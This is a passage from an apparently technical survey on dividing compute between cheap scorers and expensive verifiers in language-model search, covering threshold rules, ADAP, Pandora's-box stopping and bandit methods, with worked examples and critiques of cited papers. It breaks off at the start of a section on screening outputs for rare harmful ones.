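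Cochran's breeder can drop a variety early but can't accept one early. In *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1965), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser treated a hiring test as a decision with costs and benefits. In their two-stage problem, the employer immediately hires applicants who score high on a short test, rejects those who score low, and gives a longer test only to those in between. *A Computer Program for the Two Stage Sequential Selection Problem* (1968) solves Cronbach and Gleser's equations numerically to find the two cutoffs when the cost of testing is known.

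*A Two Stage Decision Approach to the Selection Problem* sets cutoffs that maximize the expected performance of the people hired, given the share of applicants the employer will take. Its solutions suggest that employers could save considerable testing time with little or no loss of validity, whatever that share. The longer test is worth giving only when its result might change the decision, and for many applicants it would not. These solutions come from theory rather than records of actual hiring.

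### When the cheap check can decide alone

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) derive the same three-way rule for language models in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. A cheap verifier gives each response a score w between 0 and 1, and an expensive one, such as a person reading the response closely, determines whether it is correct. They assume the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of responses scored 0.3 are correct.

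Measure every cost in expensive checks. Sending a response to the expensive verifier costs 1. Accepting it without that check costs (1 − w)A on average, where A is the harm done by accepting a wrong response. Rejecting it costs wR, where R is the loss from throwing away a correct one. The best policy takes whichever of the three is cheapest, so it

- rejects when w is below 1/R,
- accepts when w is above 1 − 1/A,
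- and calls the expensive verifier in between.

If a wrong acceptance does as much harm as wasting 100 expensive checks, and losing a correct response does as much as wasting 20, the policy rejects responses with less than a 5% chance of being correct, accepts those with more than a 99% chance, and sends the rest to the expensive verifier. When errors do little enough harm, the policy never uses the expensive verifier.

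To be useful, a low-compute verifier needs scores that are sharp as well as calibrated, meaning that many of them fall close to 0 or 1, where the policy can decide without the high-compute check. A verifier that gave every candidate in the running example a score of 5% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help separate correct candidates from incorrect ones.

### The break-even rule

In a search for one correct candidate, we don't have to guess the value of R, because a correct candidate is worth the compute it would take to find another. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, by Shaddin Dughmi, Mahdi Haghifam and Yusuf Hakan Kalayci, builds a full theory on this idea. A model generates candidates, a reward model that uses little compute scores each one, and the system runs a more compute-intensive check on some of them. The search ends at the first candidate that passes this check. No candidate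 is accepted on its score alone, so only the lower threshold remains.

Let G be the cost of generating and scoring a candidate, V the cost of an expensive check, and h the chance that a candidate with a given score will pass. Let J be the average cost of a whole search under the best policy. A check costs V and, with probability h, it ends the search and saves the cost of starting again, which is J. Checking is therefore worthwhile when hJ is greater than V, or when h exceeds

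τ = V/J.

J itself depends on the policy, so one more equation is needed. On average, a new candidate must save exactly what it costs to generate. If it saved more, a search would cost less than J, and if it saved less, a search would cost more. A candidate saves hJ − V when that is positive and nothing otherwise, so G equals the average of max(hJ − V, 0). Replacing J with V/τ gives

V × E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ × G,

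where E is the average over all the scores that candidates receive. This equation always has exactly one solution.

Suppose that in the running example 10% of candidates get a high score and 35% of those are correct, while 1.67% of the rest are correct. The base rate is still 5%. Generating and scoring a candidate takes 1 unit of compute, and for now we assume the expensive verifier makes no mistakes. If the system checks only high scorers, each candidate uses 1 + 0.1V units on average and has a 3.5% chance of ending the search. If it checks everything, each candidate uses 1 + V units and has a 5% chance of ending the search.

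| Cost of one expensive check | Break-even chance τ | Cost per success, high scorers only | Cost per success, all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 29 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 17.5% | 57 | 220 |
| 100 | 32% | 314 | 2,020 |

Checking only the candidates that the reward model scores highly takes 29 candidates per success instead of 20, because three in ten correct candidates score low, but it takes only 2.9 compute-heavy checks instead of 20. If a check uses 10 times as much compute as generating a candidate, this cuts total compute by three-quarters. If a check uses only 0.2 times as much, generating the extra candidates uses more compute than the skipped checks save, so it is better not to use the reward model. The two policies use the same total compute when a check uses exactly half as much as generating a candidate.

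The threshold can be surprisingly high. If a check takes 10 units of compute, the rule discards a candidate with a 10% chance of being correct, even though that is twice the chance of a random candidate. Checking such candidates would take an average of 100 units per success, while starting again takes 57.

Dughmi and colleagues also prove that keeping discarded candidates in reserve has no value when the rates are known. If a candidate was not worth checking when it appeared, it is still not worth checking after others have failed, because starting again takes the same amount of compute as before.

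Their theory assumes the final verifier is exact, and the rule can lead to a bad choice when it isn't. Suppose the final verifier has the running example's error rates regardless of a candidate's score. If each check takes 0.2 units, finding a correct candidate still takes less compute when the system checks every candidate (27 units) than when it checks only high scorers (32 units). But only 32% of the candidates it accepts are correct when it checks them all, compared with 83% when it checks only high scorers. Few users would accept that drop in precision to save 5 units. Screening would improve precision less if the wrong candidates that the reward model scores highly were also more likely to pass the verifier.

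### Searching when the rates are unknown

In practice nobody knows how scores relate to correctness on a new task, and the relation differs from task to task. Dughmi and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm called ADAP that uses scores only to rank candidates. When one check takes as much compute as generating ten candidates, the published procedure starts by generating 8 candidates and checking up to 6, beginning with the highest score. If none passes, it generates 32 more, ranks them together with the unchecked ones from the first round, and checks the top 12. Each later round doubles both numbers, so the next has 64 new candidates and 24 checks.

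Each round is roughly twice as large as the last, so eventually one is about as large as the best threshold rule would need for that task. All the earlier rounds together use about as much compute as that one, so the search never wastes more than a fixed multiple of the compute needed. An easy task ends in the first round or two.

The guarantee requires that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. Some assumption like this is unavoidable. If correct candidates could have any score, a searcher who knew where to look could check only those, while everyone else would have to check nearly everything. The difference in compute between them would grow with the compute each check takes.

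ADAP uses at most 154 times as much compute on average as the best policy with full knowledge of the rates, but that bound is too loose to guide a budget. Checking every candidate takes (G + V)/p compute on average. Any policy must generate at least 1/p candidates on average to find a correct one, which takes G/p. So with G = 1, checking everything never takes more than 1 + V times as much compute as the best policy. At V = 10, that is 11 times, so this simple method has a much better guarantee than ADAP. ADAP's proven bound is better only when checking a candidate takes more than 153 times as much compute as generating one.

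ADAP's measured performance is a stronger argument. The experiments used problems from HMMT, a mathematics contest for school students, and LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming tasks, and counted each check as using the same compute as ten candidates. ADAP's compute savings were 2.9 times on mathematics and 5.5 times on programming, relative to the smallest single plan that succeeds on every problem in ten random orderings of the samples. That plan uses a lot of compute because it must be large enough for the hardest problem. Relative to a plan chosen in hindsight for each ordering, the savings were 2.5 and 5.1 times. ADAP succeeded in every trial, while a fixed plan with the same average compute succeeded in 74% of the mathematics trials and 88% of the programming trials.

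ADAP still used three to four times as much compute as a benchmark that picked the numbers needing the least compute for each trial after seeing the labels. A plan that sorted the problems into ten classes by their true pass rates, and gave each class its own numbers, used about half as much compute as ADAP on mathematics and 63% as much on programming. Nobody knows those rates in advance, so these savings are an upper limit on what forecasts of difficulty could add.

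The tests excluded 33 of the 60 contest problems because they had no correct sample. On such a problem, ADAP would keep doubling its rounds forever, so a real system needs a separate rule for giving up.

### How good a cheap scorer has to be

In the ADAP experiments, the programming scorer ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one in 87% of pairs on average. The mathematics scorer did so in 60%, and was no better than chance on three problems in ten.

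Those percentages bear on how strict a first stage can be. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong candidates follow two normal curves of equal width, 5% of candidates are correct, and a compute-heavy check takes 10 units. Without screening, a success takes 220 units on average.

| Pairs ranked correctly | Correct lost if half the wrong are dropped | Cost per success | Correct lost if 90% of the wrong are dropped | Cost per success |
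|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 191 | 82% | 233 |
| 71% | 21% | 156 | 69% | 134 |
| 87% | 6% | 132 | 39% | 74 |

Mild screening with the weakest scorer saves a little compute, but strict screening with it is worse than no screening. With the best scorer, strict screening cuts compute use by two-thirds, even though it discards 40% of the correct candidates. Setting a scorer's cutoff therefore requires measuring its quality first, and a weak scorer should remove only the obvious failures.

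The middle row is *HSRM*, which scores a solution from the language model's internal activations, the large arrays of numbers the model computes for every word it writes. These numbers contain evidence about whether the solution is right. HSRM feeds the numbers from the end of each reasoning step to a network with about 2 million parameters. It never reads the text, so it needs roughly 100,000 times less arithmetic per candidate than a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On grade-school problems, HSRM ranked 71% of pairs of solutions correctly, while a network of similar size that read only the text ranked 52%, barely better than chance.

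In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, HSRM matched or beat a text-reading scorer with 55 million parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model still beat HSRM on harder problems, most clearly on AIME. With models that think at length before they answer, HSRM worked better when it read only the final answer section. For one such model, this raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 67% to 88%, probably because the earlier text includes mistakes that the model later fixes.

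These experiments mostly use HSRM to make the final choice. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight solutions to each MATH-500 problem, HSRM picked a correct one for 57% of the problems, although at least one was correct for 87%. Passing HSRM's top three or four solutions to a stronger verifier should recover some of the difference. HSRM needs access to the generator's internals, which commercial APIs do not normally provide. It also needs labelled solutions for training. Going from 25 training problems to 500 raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 83.4% to 86.2%.

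### Checking partial solutions

A check that uses little compute can run before a candidate is finished, so that dropping the candidate also saves the compute needed to write the rest. Suppose the scorer from the break-even example worked just as well on half-written candidates. The first half of each candidate would take 0.5 units, and only 10% of candidates would go on to the second half. With checks at 10 units, the compute per success would fall from 57 units to (0.5 + 0.05 + 1)/0.035, or 44. With checks at 0.2 units, it would fall to 16, so screening would now use less compute than checking everything, which takes 24.

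However, half a solution offers less evidence than a whole one. If the early check still passed 10% of candidates but kept fewer of the correct ones, it would be worthwhile at the higher compute requirement only if it kept at least 54% of them, compared with 70% for the check on finished candidates. Losses also compound across checkpoints, so ten checks that each keep 97% of the correct partial solutions together keep 74%.

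Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, screens possible moves at each step of a solution. The model proposes several next moves in a fixed format. Simple rules remove obviously invalid moves, such as one that uses an undefined symbol. A small learned model ranks the rest, and a verifier checks the top few, whose number varies by step. The table shows the effect of adding each part, measured on 500 MATH problems with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as the generator.

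| System | Verifier calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verify every proposed move | 64 | 45.0% |
| Add the validity rules | 58 | 47.6% |
| Add the ranking | 54 | 51.8% |
| Vary the number of checks | 44.8 | 55.2% |

Beam search, a standard method that keeps the four best partial solutions at each step, reached 51.8% with 64 calls. Qu's system was 3.4 points more accurate with 30% fewer calls (the paper's abstract gives 44%, which these figures don't support). The count leaves out the work of ranking moves, which is relatively small only if the verifier uses a lot of compute.

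It is also unclear why varying the number of checks helps so much. Qu's explanation is that hard choices deserve more checks, but the formula assigns more checks when the ranking scores are widely spread, which would normally indicate an easy choice. Anyone copying the method would benefit from testing the varying number of checks on their own data.

How finely to check is a separate choice. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) models it with a version of the fixed-plan cost formula in which a finer check uses more compute, so the same budget covers fewer candidates. The paper compares a verifier that scores whole solutions with one that scores every step.

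| MATH-500 problems | Whole solutions, 4 candidates | Every step, 4 candidates | Whole solutions, 32 candidates | Every step, 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Hard | 41.2% | 43.8% | 55.4% | 63.1% |

Step-by-step checking was better on hard problems, especially with more candidates, and worse on easy ones at both sizes. Krasniqi and colleagues' own figures contradict their conclusion that a large enough budget favours step-by-step checking on easy problems too. Their theorem about the budget at which to switch is also unreliable, because it defines difficulty as the chance of success but then treats a larger value as a harder problem. The data do support checking each step on problems the model usually fails and checking only the finished solution on problems it usually solves.

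### Certifying many candidates under one budget

Someone building a library of proofs or a training set keeps checking after the first candidate passes. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates from the break-even example, and each exact check takes 10 units of compute. Checking the 100 high scorers takes 1,000 units and certifies 35 candidates, or 29 units each. Checking the other 900 takes 9,000 units and certifies 15 more, or 600 units each. Generating new candidates and checking only their high scorers takes 57 units per certified candidate, so checking the low scorers makes sense only if new candidates are unavailable or take more than 20 units each to produce.

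Real checks are noisy, and a candidate may have to satisfy several requirements, each with a separate check that uses a different amount of compute. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for a fixed set of candidates. Each call to a verifier returns a noisy score for one requirement. A candidate is good if its average score on every requirement would exceed the required level after unlimited calls. The system has to certify as many good candidates as it can within the budget, while keeping the chance of even one false certificate below a limit δ. This is stricter than requiring a minimum precision, which would allow a few errors in a long list.

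The cost of certifying a candidate is approximately

log(1/δ) × the sum, over its requirements, of 2c/m²,

where c is the price of one call and m is the margin by which the candidate's true average exceeds the required level. With δ at 5%, a single requirement with a margin of 0.2 takes about 150 calls, and one with a margin of 0.05 takes about 2,400. Sixteen clearly good candidates therefore cost as much to certify as one that is barely good enough.

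The best strategy therefore certifies the good candidates that need the fewest verifier calls and leaves the marginal ones undecided, even though they are good. Xue and colleagues prove that their algorithm, BMA-GAI, certifies about as many as any method could when δ is very small. The algorithm doesn't know the margins in advance, so it estimates a range for the number of calls each candidate needs and works on one that might still need the fewest. It checks whichever of that candidate's requirements has had the fewest calls relative to its estimated need. It also occasionally checks neglected candidates in case their early scores were unlucky. The algorithm can rule out a candidate that clearly fails one requirement without settling the others.

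The guarantee covers random noise in the scores but not repeated mistakes, so a persuasive wrong proof counts as "good" if its average score is above the required level. BMA-GAI also takes its candidates as given, so the split of compute between generating and checking has to come from a calculation like the one above.

### Correct candidates lost early

A later check can't recover a correct candidate that an earlier one dropped. If the first check keeps 70% of correct candidates and the second accepts 90% of those, 63% pass both, and even a perfect second check would raise that only to 70%.

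The harm from losing correct candidates depends on whether the losses are random. If they are, the system can compensate by generating more candidates. Suppose instead that the scorer rejects every correct candidate on 30% of tasks, perhaps because the solution needs an unusual method, and none on the other 70%. The average loss is still 30%, as in the break-even example, but a system that checks only high-scoring candidates will fail on 30% of tasks however many it generates. Such losses are probably worst on difficult tasks, since Zhou and colleagues found that language-model verifiers accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder.

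ADAP has some protection against misleading scores because it never discards an unchecked candidate. As its rounds grow, it checks further down the ranking, so it can still reach a correct candidate with a poor score, though late and after using a lot of compute. The break-even rule discards such candidates permanently, and is the better policy only if the planner's estimates of h are right for the task. When a system selects among partial solutions, dropping a path also drops every possible completion of it, and the search has to find the same idea again.

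These losses are also hard to notice, because a stricter first stage usually raises the precision of the output even as it discards more correct candidates. When correct candidates are rare, measuring the loss directly requires checking a large sample of the rejected candidates. In the example, 1.67% of the rejected candidates are correct. Checking 90 of them would use 900 units of compute and would find no correct ones 22% of the time. A better test is to run the scorer on candidates already known to be correct, from earlier work or from a pilot without screening. If it rejected 15 out of 50, the 95% interval for its loss rate would run from 18% to 45%.

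Kiyani and colleagues build such audits into the system's normal operation. Their algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, sends every response with a middling score to the expensive verifier, along with a small random share of the responses it would otherwise accept or reject outright. It uses the results to adjust both thresholds. Each time the expensive verifier finds a wrong response, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold if the response scored above it and lowers the threshold slightly if not. The step sizes are set so that the share of wrong responses scoring above the threshold settles at a chosen target. A response that had a one in twenty chance of being audited counts twenty times as much as one that was certain to be checked, to account for similar responses that went unchecked.

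They prove that both error rates stay close to their targets for any stream of tasks, without assuming anything about how good the cheap verifier is or whether the generator changes along the way. The proof assumes the expensive verifier is always right. It also allows for a margin of error that shrinks only as evidence accumulates, which happens slowly for wrongly rejected candidates when the base rate is 5%.

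## When to stop generating

So far, each candidate has been either correct or wrong, so a search can stop once it finds a correct one. But many outputs vary in quality. One working program may run faster than another, and one summary may be clearer than another, so the next draw might always be better than the best one so far. We therefore need to decide when a possible improvement is no longer worth the compute for another draw.

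The standard form of this problem comes from economics. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) describes Pandora choosing among closed boxes. Each box has an opening fee and holds a reward of unknown size, but she knows how likely each size is. She can open boxes in any order, stop whenever she likes, and keep the best reward she has found. Here a box is a candidate, and the fee c is the compute needed to generate and score it, expressed in the same units as quality.

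### The reservation value

Suppose the best candidate so far has quality z. A new draw of quality X improves on it by X − z if X is higher, and by nothing otherwise. Another draw is worth exactly its cost when

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

The z that solves this equation is the reservation value, and the rule is to keep drawing until a candidate reaches it. Until then, one more draw gains enough on average to justify the compute it uses. After that, no further draw does, because the best candidate so far can only improve, which leaves less to gain. The break-even rule for compute-heavy checks follows from the same equation.

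Suppose candidate quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each draw uses compute worth 0.02 on the same scale. One more draw improves on a candidate of quality z by (1 − z)²/2 on average. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives 1 − z = 0.2, so the searcher stops at the first candidate of 0.8 or better. One candidate in five is that good, so the search takes five draws on average and uses compute worth 0.10. The accepted candidate averages 0.90, which leaves a net value of 0.80.

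That the net value equals the reservation value is no coincidence. If a draw reaches z with probability P, the search takes 1/P draws on average, and its net value is

z + (E[max(X − z, 0)] − c)/P,

where the bracket is zero by the definition of z.

If the number of draws is fixed at N, the best draw averages N/(N + 1), and the net value N/(N + 1) − 0.02N is highest at six draws, where it is 0.737. Stopping at 0.8 does better because the number of draws then depends on the values drawn, which is also why rejection sampling beat best-of-N. In 11% of searches, the first ten draws are all below 0.8. A limit on the number of draws wouldn't change the cutoff, and a searcher who reached the limit would take the best candidate so far.

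*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) compares best-of-N with drawing candidates one at a time and deciding after each whether to stop. If quality is measured as the share of the generator's outputs that a candidate beats, the results hold for any generator. With an average of N draws, the one-at-a-time method reaches a quality of 1 − 1/(2N), while best-of-N reaches N/(N + 1). When matching the quality of best-of-N, it saves a fraction 1/2 − 1/(2N) of the draws on average, which is the most any stopping rule can save. The saving is 40% at N = 5 and approaches half as N grows.

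Drawing candidates one at a time is slow, but small batches keep most of the gain. In the example, drawing three at a time lowers both the best cutoff and the net value to 0.785, and the search takes about two rounds on average instead of five.

### Why a riskier generator can be better

The reservation value depends only on candidates better than z, so making the bad candidates worse doesn't change it, while spreading out the good ones raises it. Suppose each draw from a second generator also uses compute worth 0.02 in quality, and 85% of its candidates are worthless and 15% are perfect. Its average quality is 0.15, against 0.50 for the first generator, but its reservation value is 1 − 0.02/0.15, or 0.87. With unlimited draws, the second generator is the better choice.

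Weitzman proved that when the boxes differ, the searcher should open the unopened box with the highest reservation value next, and stop once the best reward so far exceeds the reservation values of all the unopened boxes. His example is a research department with two possible technologies. The first costs 15, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The first is cheaper, faster and better on average, but with interest at 10% per period, starting with the second is worth 56.3 and starting with the first 55.9, because the department can still develop the first technology if the second fails.

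When every success is worth the same amount R, the reservation value is R − c/p, where p is the chance of success per draw. In the running example c/p is 28 units, so if the verifier never accepted a wrong candidate, a search would be worth starting whenever a correct candidate is worth more than 28 units. As long as p is known, a search worth starting is also worth continuing after any number of failures.

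### Learning the distribution during the search

A searcher seldom knows in advance how the quality of candidates for a new task will vary. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that the reservation rule remains optimal, with reservation values recalculated after each draw, if the way the searcher learns makes those values fall as results come in. The rule could fail if a good result could raise them. For example, a first candidate that scores 0.9 might suggest that the task allows much better ones. Drawing again would then have value as information, and comparing one draw's gain with the compute it uses omits that value.

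*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies Pandora's problem to language models. Its algorithm estimates the reservation value from the scores so far, adds a margin for uncertainty that shrinks with more draws, and stops when the best score exceeds the total. Erring on the high side makes sense because an unnecessary draw wastes only c, while stopping too early prevents the algorithm from finding a better candidate or improving its estimate.

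The theory assumes independent draws from one model, a reward model that always gives the same response the same score, a known cost c per draw, and a known family of distributions. The family has to be restricted in some way because no algorithm can limit its losses against every possible distribution. For rewards that follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, the reservation value is μ ln(μ/c). Kalayci and colleagues prove that the loss from not knowing μ is at most on the order of μ, ignoring logarithmic factors. If a draw costs 1% of μ, a search with μ known nets 4.6μ, so the guarantee still allows a substantial loss, and the experiments are more informative than the guarantee.

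The practical version also has to handle reward models whose typical scores differ greatly from prompt to prompt. After a minimum number of draws, it works as follows:

1. Fit a curve to the scores above the median, and use it to estimate the 99th percentile for this prompt.
2. Convert each score to an "acceptance rate", which is 100% at or above that benchmark, 95% at 0.1 points below it and 54% at one point below.
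3. Calculate the reservation value on this scale from a cautious estimate of the curve.
4. Stop if the best response reaches it, and otherwise draw again.

Kalayci and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, using 960 stored responses for each combination. With the same average number of draws, the adaptive method beat best-of-N in more than 54% of comparisons for most compute levels, where 50% would mean no difference. It needed 15–35% fewer draws to reach the same acceptance rate as best-of-N, with the largest savings at the strictest targets.

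The 15–35% savings come from a variant in which the user sets a target acceptance rate directly, so they reflect how well the method estimates the benchmark more than how well it weighs compute against quality. The savings are plausible, since even a searcher who knew the distribution could save at most half.

*BEACON* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem. It starts with a prior over the distribution of rewards, updates it after each sample, and stops when the expected gain no longer justifies the compute for another sample. It needs no training beforehand.

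### Allowing for noise in the scores

These savings are measured in reward-model scores, which are an imperfect guide to quality. The highest of many noisy scores usually belongs to a candidate both good and lucky, so it overstates that candidate's quality. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score adds independent noise with the same distribution. The highest of 16 scores then averages 2.5, but the quality of the candidate with that score averages only 1.25.

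The remedy is to replace each score with the candidate's expected quality given that score. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) states Pandora's rule in this form, with search stopping when the highest expected reward so far exceeds the reservation values of all unopened boxes. Those values must also come from the distribution of expected quality, not of raw scores. In the example, half the variation in scores is noise, so a candidate's expected quality is half its score. The table shows the result when each draw subtracts 0.02 from the payoff.

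| | Stops at a score of | Average draws | Average true quality | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 1.66 | 21 | 2.08 | 1.66 |
| Noisy scores, corrected | 2.14 | 15 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| Noisy scores, taken at face value | 2.55 | 28 | 1.56 | 0.99 |

A searcher who corrects for noise in the scores generates fewer candidates than one with exact scores, because the expected real improvement from each candidate is smaller. A searcher who takes the noisy scores at face value generates almost twice as many candidates as one who corrects them, and expects a net value of 2.55 but gets 0.99.

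Halving the score works here only because both curves are normal. With a real reward model, expected quality can fall at the highest scores, where a labelled pilot has few examples.

### New candidates or more tests of old ones

If the noise changes from one check to the next, it can be worth checking a promising candidate again instead of generating a new one. Choosing between these options with a fixed number of checks is the infinitely-many-armed bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose average payouts a player can learn only by pulling the arm. Here each candidate is an arm and each check is a pull. There are more arms than the player could ever try, and only the true quality of the final choice matters.

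*Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* (Aziz, Jamieson and Aslam, 2018) illustrates the dilemma with 3,795 entries to a cartoon caption contest, which readers had rated for funniness. An algorithm limited to a few randomly chosen captions quickly found a fairly good one, but such a small sample seldom included one close to the best. Considering more captions could lead to a better one, but required many more ratings.

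The right number of candidates depends on how common near-best ones are. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) describes this with a number β, where the share of candidates within ε of the best possible quality is roughly ε^β. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, β is 1. A larger β means near-best candidates are rarer.

Among K candidates, the best typically falls short of the maximum quality by about K^(−1/β). Even if all n checks went to one candidate, they would measure its quality only to within about n^(−1/2). These two distances are equal at K = n^(β/2), which suggests stopping there, because with more candidates the best ones are too close together to tell apart. If β is above 2, this K exceeds n, so the budget can't cover enough candidates and the rarity of good ones becomes the main limit.

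Carpentier and Valko prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the shortfall from the maximum shrinks as n^(−1/2) when β is below 2 and as n^(−1/β) when β is above 2, and that no algorithm can improve on these rates. The table ignores constant factors.

| β | Share of candidates within 0.1 of the best | Candidates to draw with 10,000 checks | Increase in checks that halves the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
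| 0.5 | 32% | 10 | 4 times |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 4 times |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 16 times |

The SiRI algorithm checks every candidate once, then keeps rechecking whichever could still plausibly be the best, and finally chooses the one it has checked most. It can estimate β from the data with little loss. The shortfall shrinks faster if the best candidates pass every check, as a flawless program passes every test, because their results hardly vary. In that case, if β is at most 1, the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/n, so halving it takes about twice as many checks.

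A simpler method needs no β. Aziz and colleagues check each candidate once, drop the worse half, check each survivor twice as many times, and repeat until one is left. Starting with 64 candidates, this takes six rounds of 64 checks, or 384 in all. Dropping half after a single noisy check loses some good candidates, but the average quality of the group tends to rise each round. Aziz and colleagues prove that the method comes close to the theoretical limit for any distribution of quality.

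Gong and Sellke (2023), in *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits*, also make no assumption about the distribution. Near-best candidates could then be arbitrarily rare, so they set a different target: a candidate whose quality is within ε of the top share η, with a failure probability of at most δ. When only the average number of checks matters, their algorithm needs on the order of

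log(1/η) log(1/δ) / (ηε²)

checks, which is within a factor of log(1/η) of the minimum. Cutting the failure probability from 1% to 0.01% doubles this figure, whereas it quadrupled the best previous guarantee.

With a strict limit of N checks, they show that the lowest possible failure probability falls as exp(−cN/log²N). The log²N term makes a strict limit less efficient than a limit on the average number of checks, because an unlucky search can't be extended. The constant c depends on the two quality levels being separated. It is 0.040 for candidates that pass 90% and 80% of checks, and 0.020 for candidates that pass 60% and 50%, so at very low failure probabilities the first pair takes about half as many checks to separate as the second.

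All these results count only checks, so when generating a candidate takes a lot of compute, it is again better to generate fewer candidates and test each one more. The results also assume that a candidate's average result equals its true quality, which is false when the verifier repeats its mistakes.

### Many tasks on one budget

The system can stop work on a task once the verifier accepts a candidate, since further candidates don't raise precision. A budget often covers many tasks, so the compute saved on one can go to another. Iyengar measured the benefit on competitive programming problems, using each problem's public tests as the verifier. The unit of budget is one sample from an 8-billion-parameter model.

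| Budget per task | Success, fixed plan | Success, stopping at first acceptance | Budget used when stopping | Success, savings moved to unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9% | 2.8% | 95% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 7.1% | 6.9% | 93% | 7.8% |
| 64 | 11.0% | 10.9% | 85% | 11.6% |
| 256 | 15.3% | 15.2% | 75% | 16.0% |

Stopping at the first acceptance saves 5–25% of the budget with almost no loss of success. Using the saved compute on unsolved tasks adds an average of 0.56 points over the fixed plan, about as much as choosing the best fixed plan in hindsight. The policy in the last column also re-estimates each task's difficulty after every rejection and may switch models, but most of the gain comes from sharing the budget across tasks. The gain is small because most of these tasks are never solved by any model, so extra draws rarely help.

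The order of attempts can matter much more. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of working through a set of tasks. The first keeps trying each task until it is solved. The second tries every unsolved task once per round. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time on 50 easy tasks and 1% of the time on 50 hard ones, mixed in an unknown order. With 1,000 attempts, the first method solves about 20 tasks, because each hard one takes 100 attempts on average. The second solves all 50 easy tasks with about 100 attempts and about nine hard ones with the rest.

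Meir and colleagues prove that for a large pool of tasks of unknown difficulty, making one attempt per visit to a task is at least as good as making any other number. An untried task is always more likely to be solved on the next attempt than one that has already failed. They extend the result to any verifier that accepts correct candidates more often than wrong ones, and find savings in attempts, tokens and money on mathematics, programming and software repair.

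Bae shows that taking tasks in rotation is the best policy when nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Doing better requires information about which tasks are solvable. Even with that information, a system can easily send attempts to the wrong tasks, especially when it runs them in parallel and has to assign them all in advance. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, then after k attempts, the next one adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of solving the task. That next attempt is worth making if this increase exceeds the attempt's cost divided by the value of a solution.

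| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts, if one costs 2% of a solution's value | Attempts, if one costs 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 10% | 16 | 38 |
| 5% | 18 | 63 |
| 3% | 14 | 89 |
| 1% | 0 | 161 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

The best number of attempts per task rises with difficulty up to a point, then soon falls to zero. A larger budget moves that point towards harder tasks. Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing compute among tasks and found at least 13 that give the hardest tasks the most attempts. On sets where the model already solved most tasks, the best rule of this kind achieved at least half of the possible improvement over dividing compute equally. On hard sets it achieved at most 13% of the possible improvement, even when it used the true success rates.

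### Giving up on a task

No number of failures proves that a generator can't solve a task, so the system has to decide when to give up based on the falling chance of success. Under the beta-binomial model fitted to the MATH data earlier, with α = 0.33 and β = 0.88 (a different β from the bandit's), the chance that the next attempt succeeds after j failures is 0.33/(1.21 + j). If an attempt uses compute worth 2% of the value of a solution, the system should stop after 16 failures, by which point it has solved 67% of tasks. If an attempt uses compute worth 0.2%, it should stop after 164 failures, with 84% of tasks solved. The system only needs to consider the next attempt, because the chance of success keeps falling with each failure and no later attempt would be more worthwhile.

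This model doesn't allow for strictly impossible tasks. If 5% of tasks are impossible, the limits fall from 16 to 14 and from 164 to about 125. Allowing for them matters more in a long search, because their share of the unsolved tasks grows from 14% after 16 failures to 25% after 164.

Switching to another model is an alternative to giving up, but different models tend to fail on the same tasks. In Iyengar's data, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two raised coverage by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

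False acceptances are another reason to give up early, as in the programming experiments by Stroebl and colleagues. They matter more when the budget moves to unsolved tasks, where correct candidates are rarest. Suppose the running example's verifier checks each MATH candidate once, and a wrong submission loses as much as a correct one gains. Submitting an accepted candidate is then worthwhile only if it had at least a 10% chance of being correct before the check. The next candidate's chance is 12% after two rejections and 9% after three, so the system should give up after three rejections, even if compute is free.

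## Oversight pipelines with rare harmful outputs and scarce human reviewers

A search can stop at the first good candidate, but an oversight system has to screen every output for harmful ones, which are rare. A harmful output that it misses may reach a user, and generating more outputs doesn't correct the mistake. In the earlier formulas, p is now the share of outputs that are harmful, and t and f are the shares of harmful and harmless outputs that a check flags.

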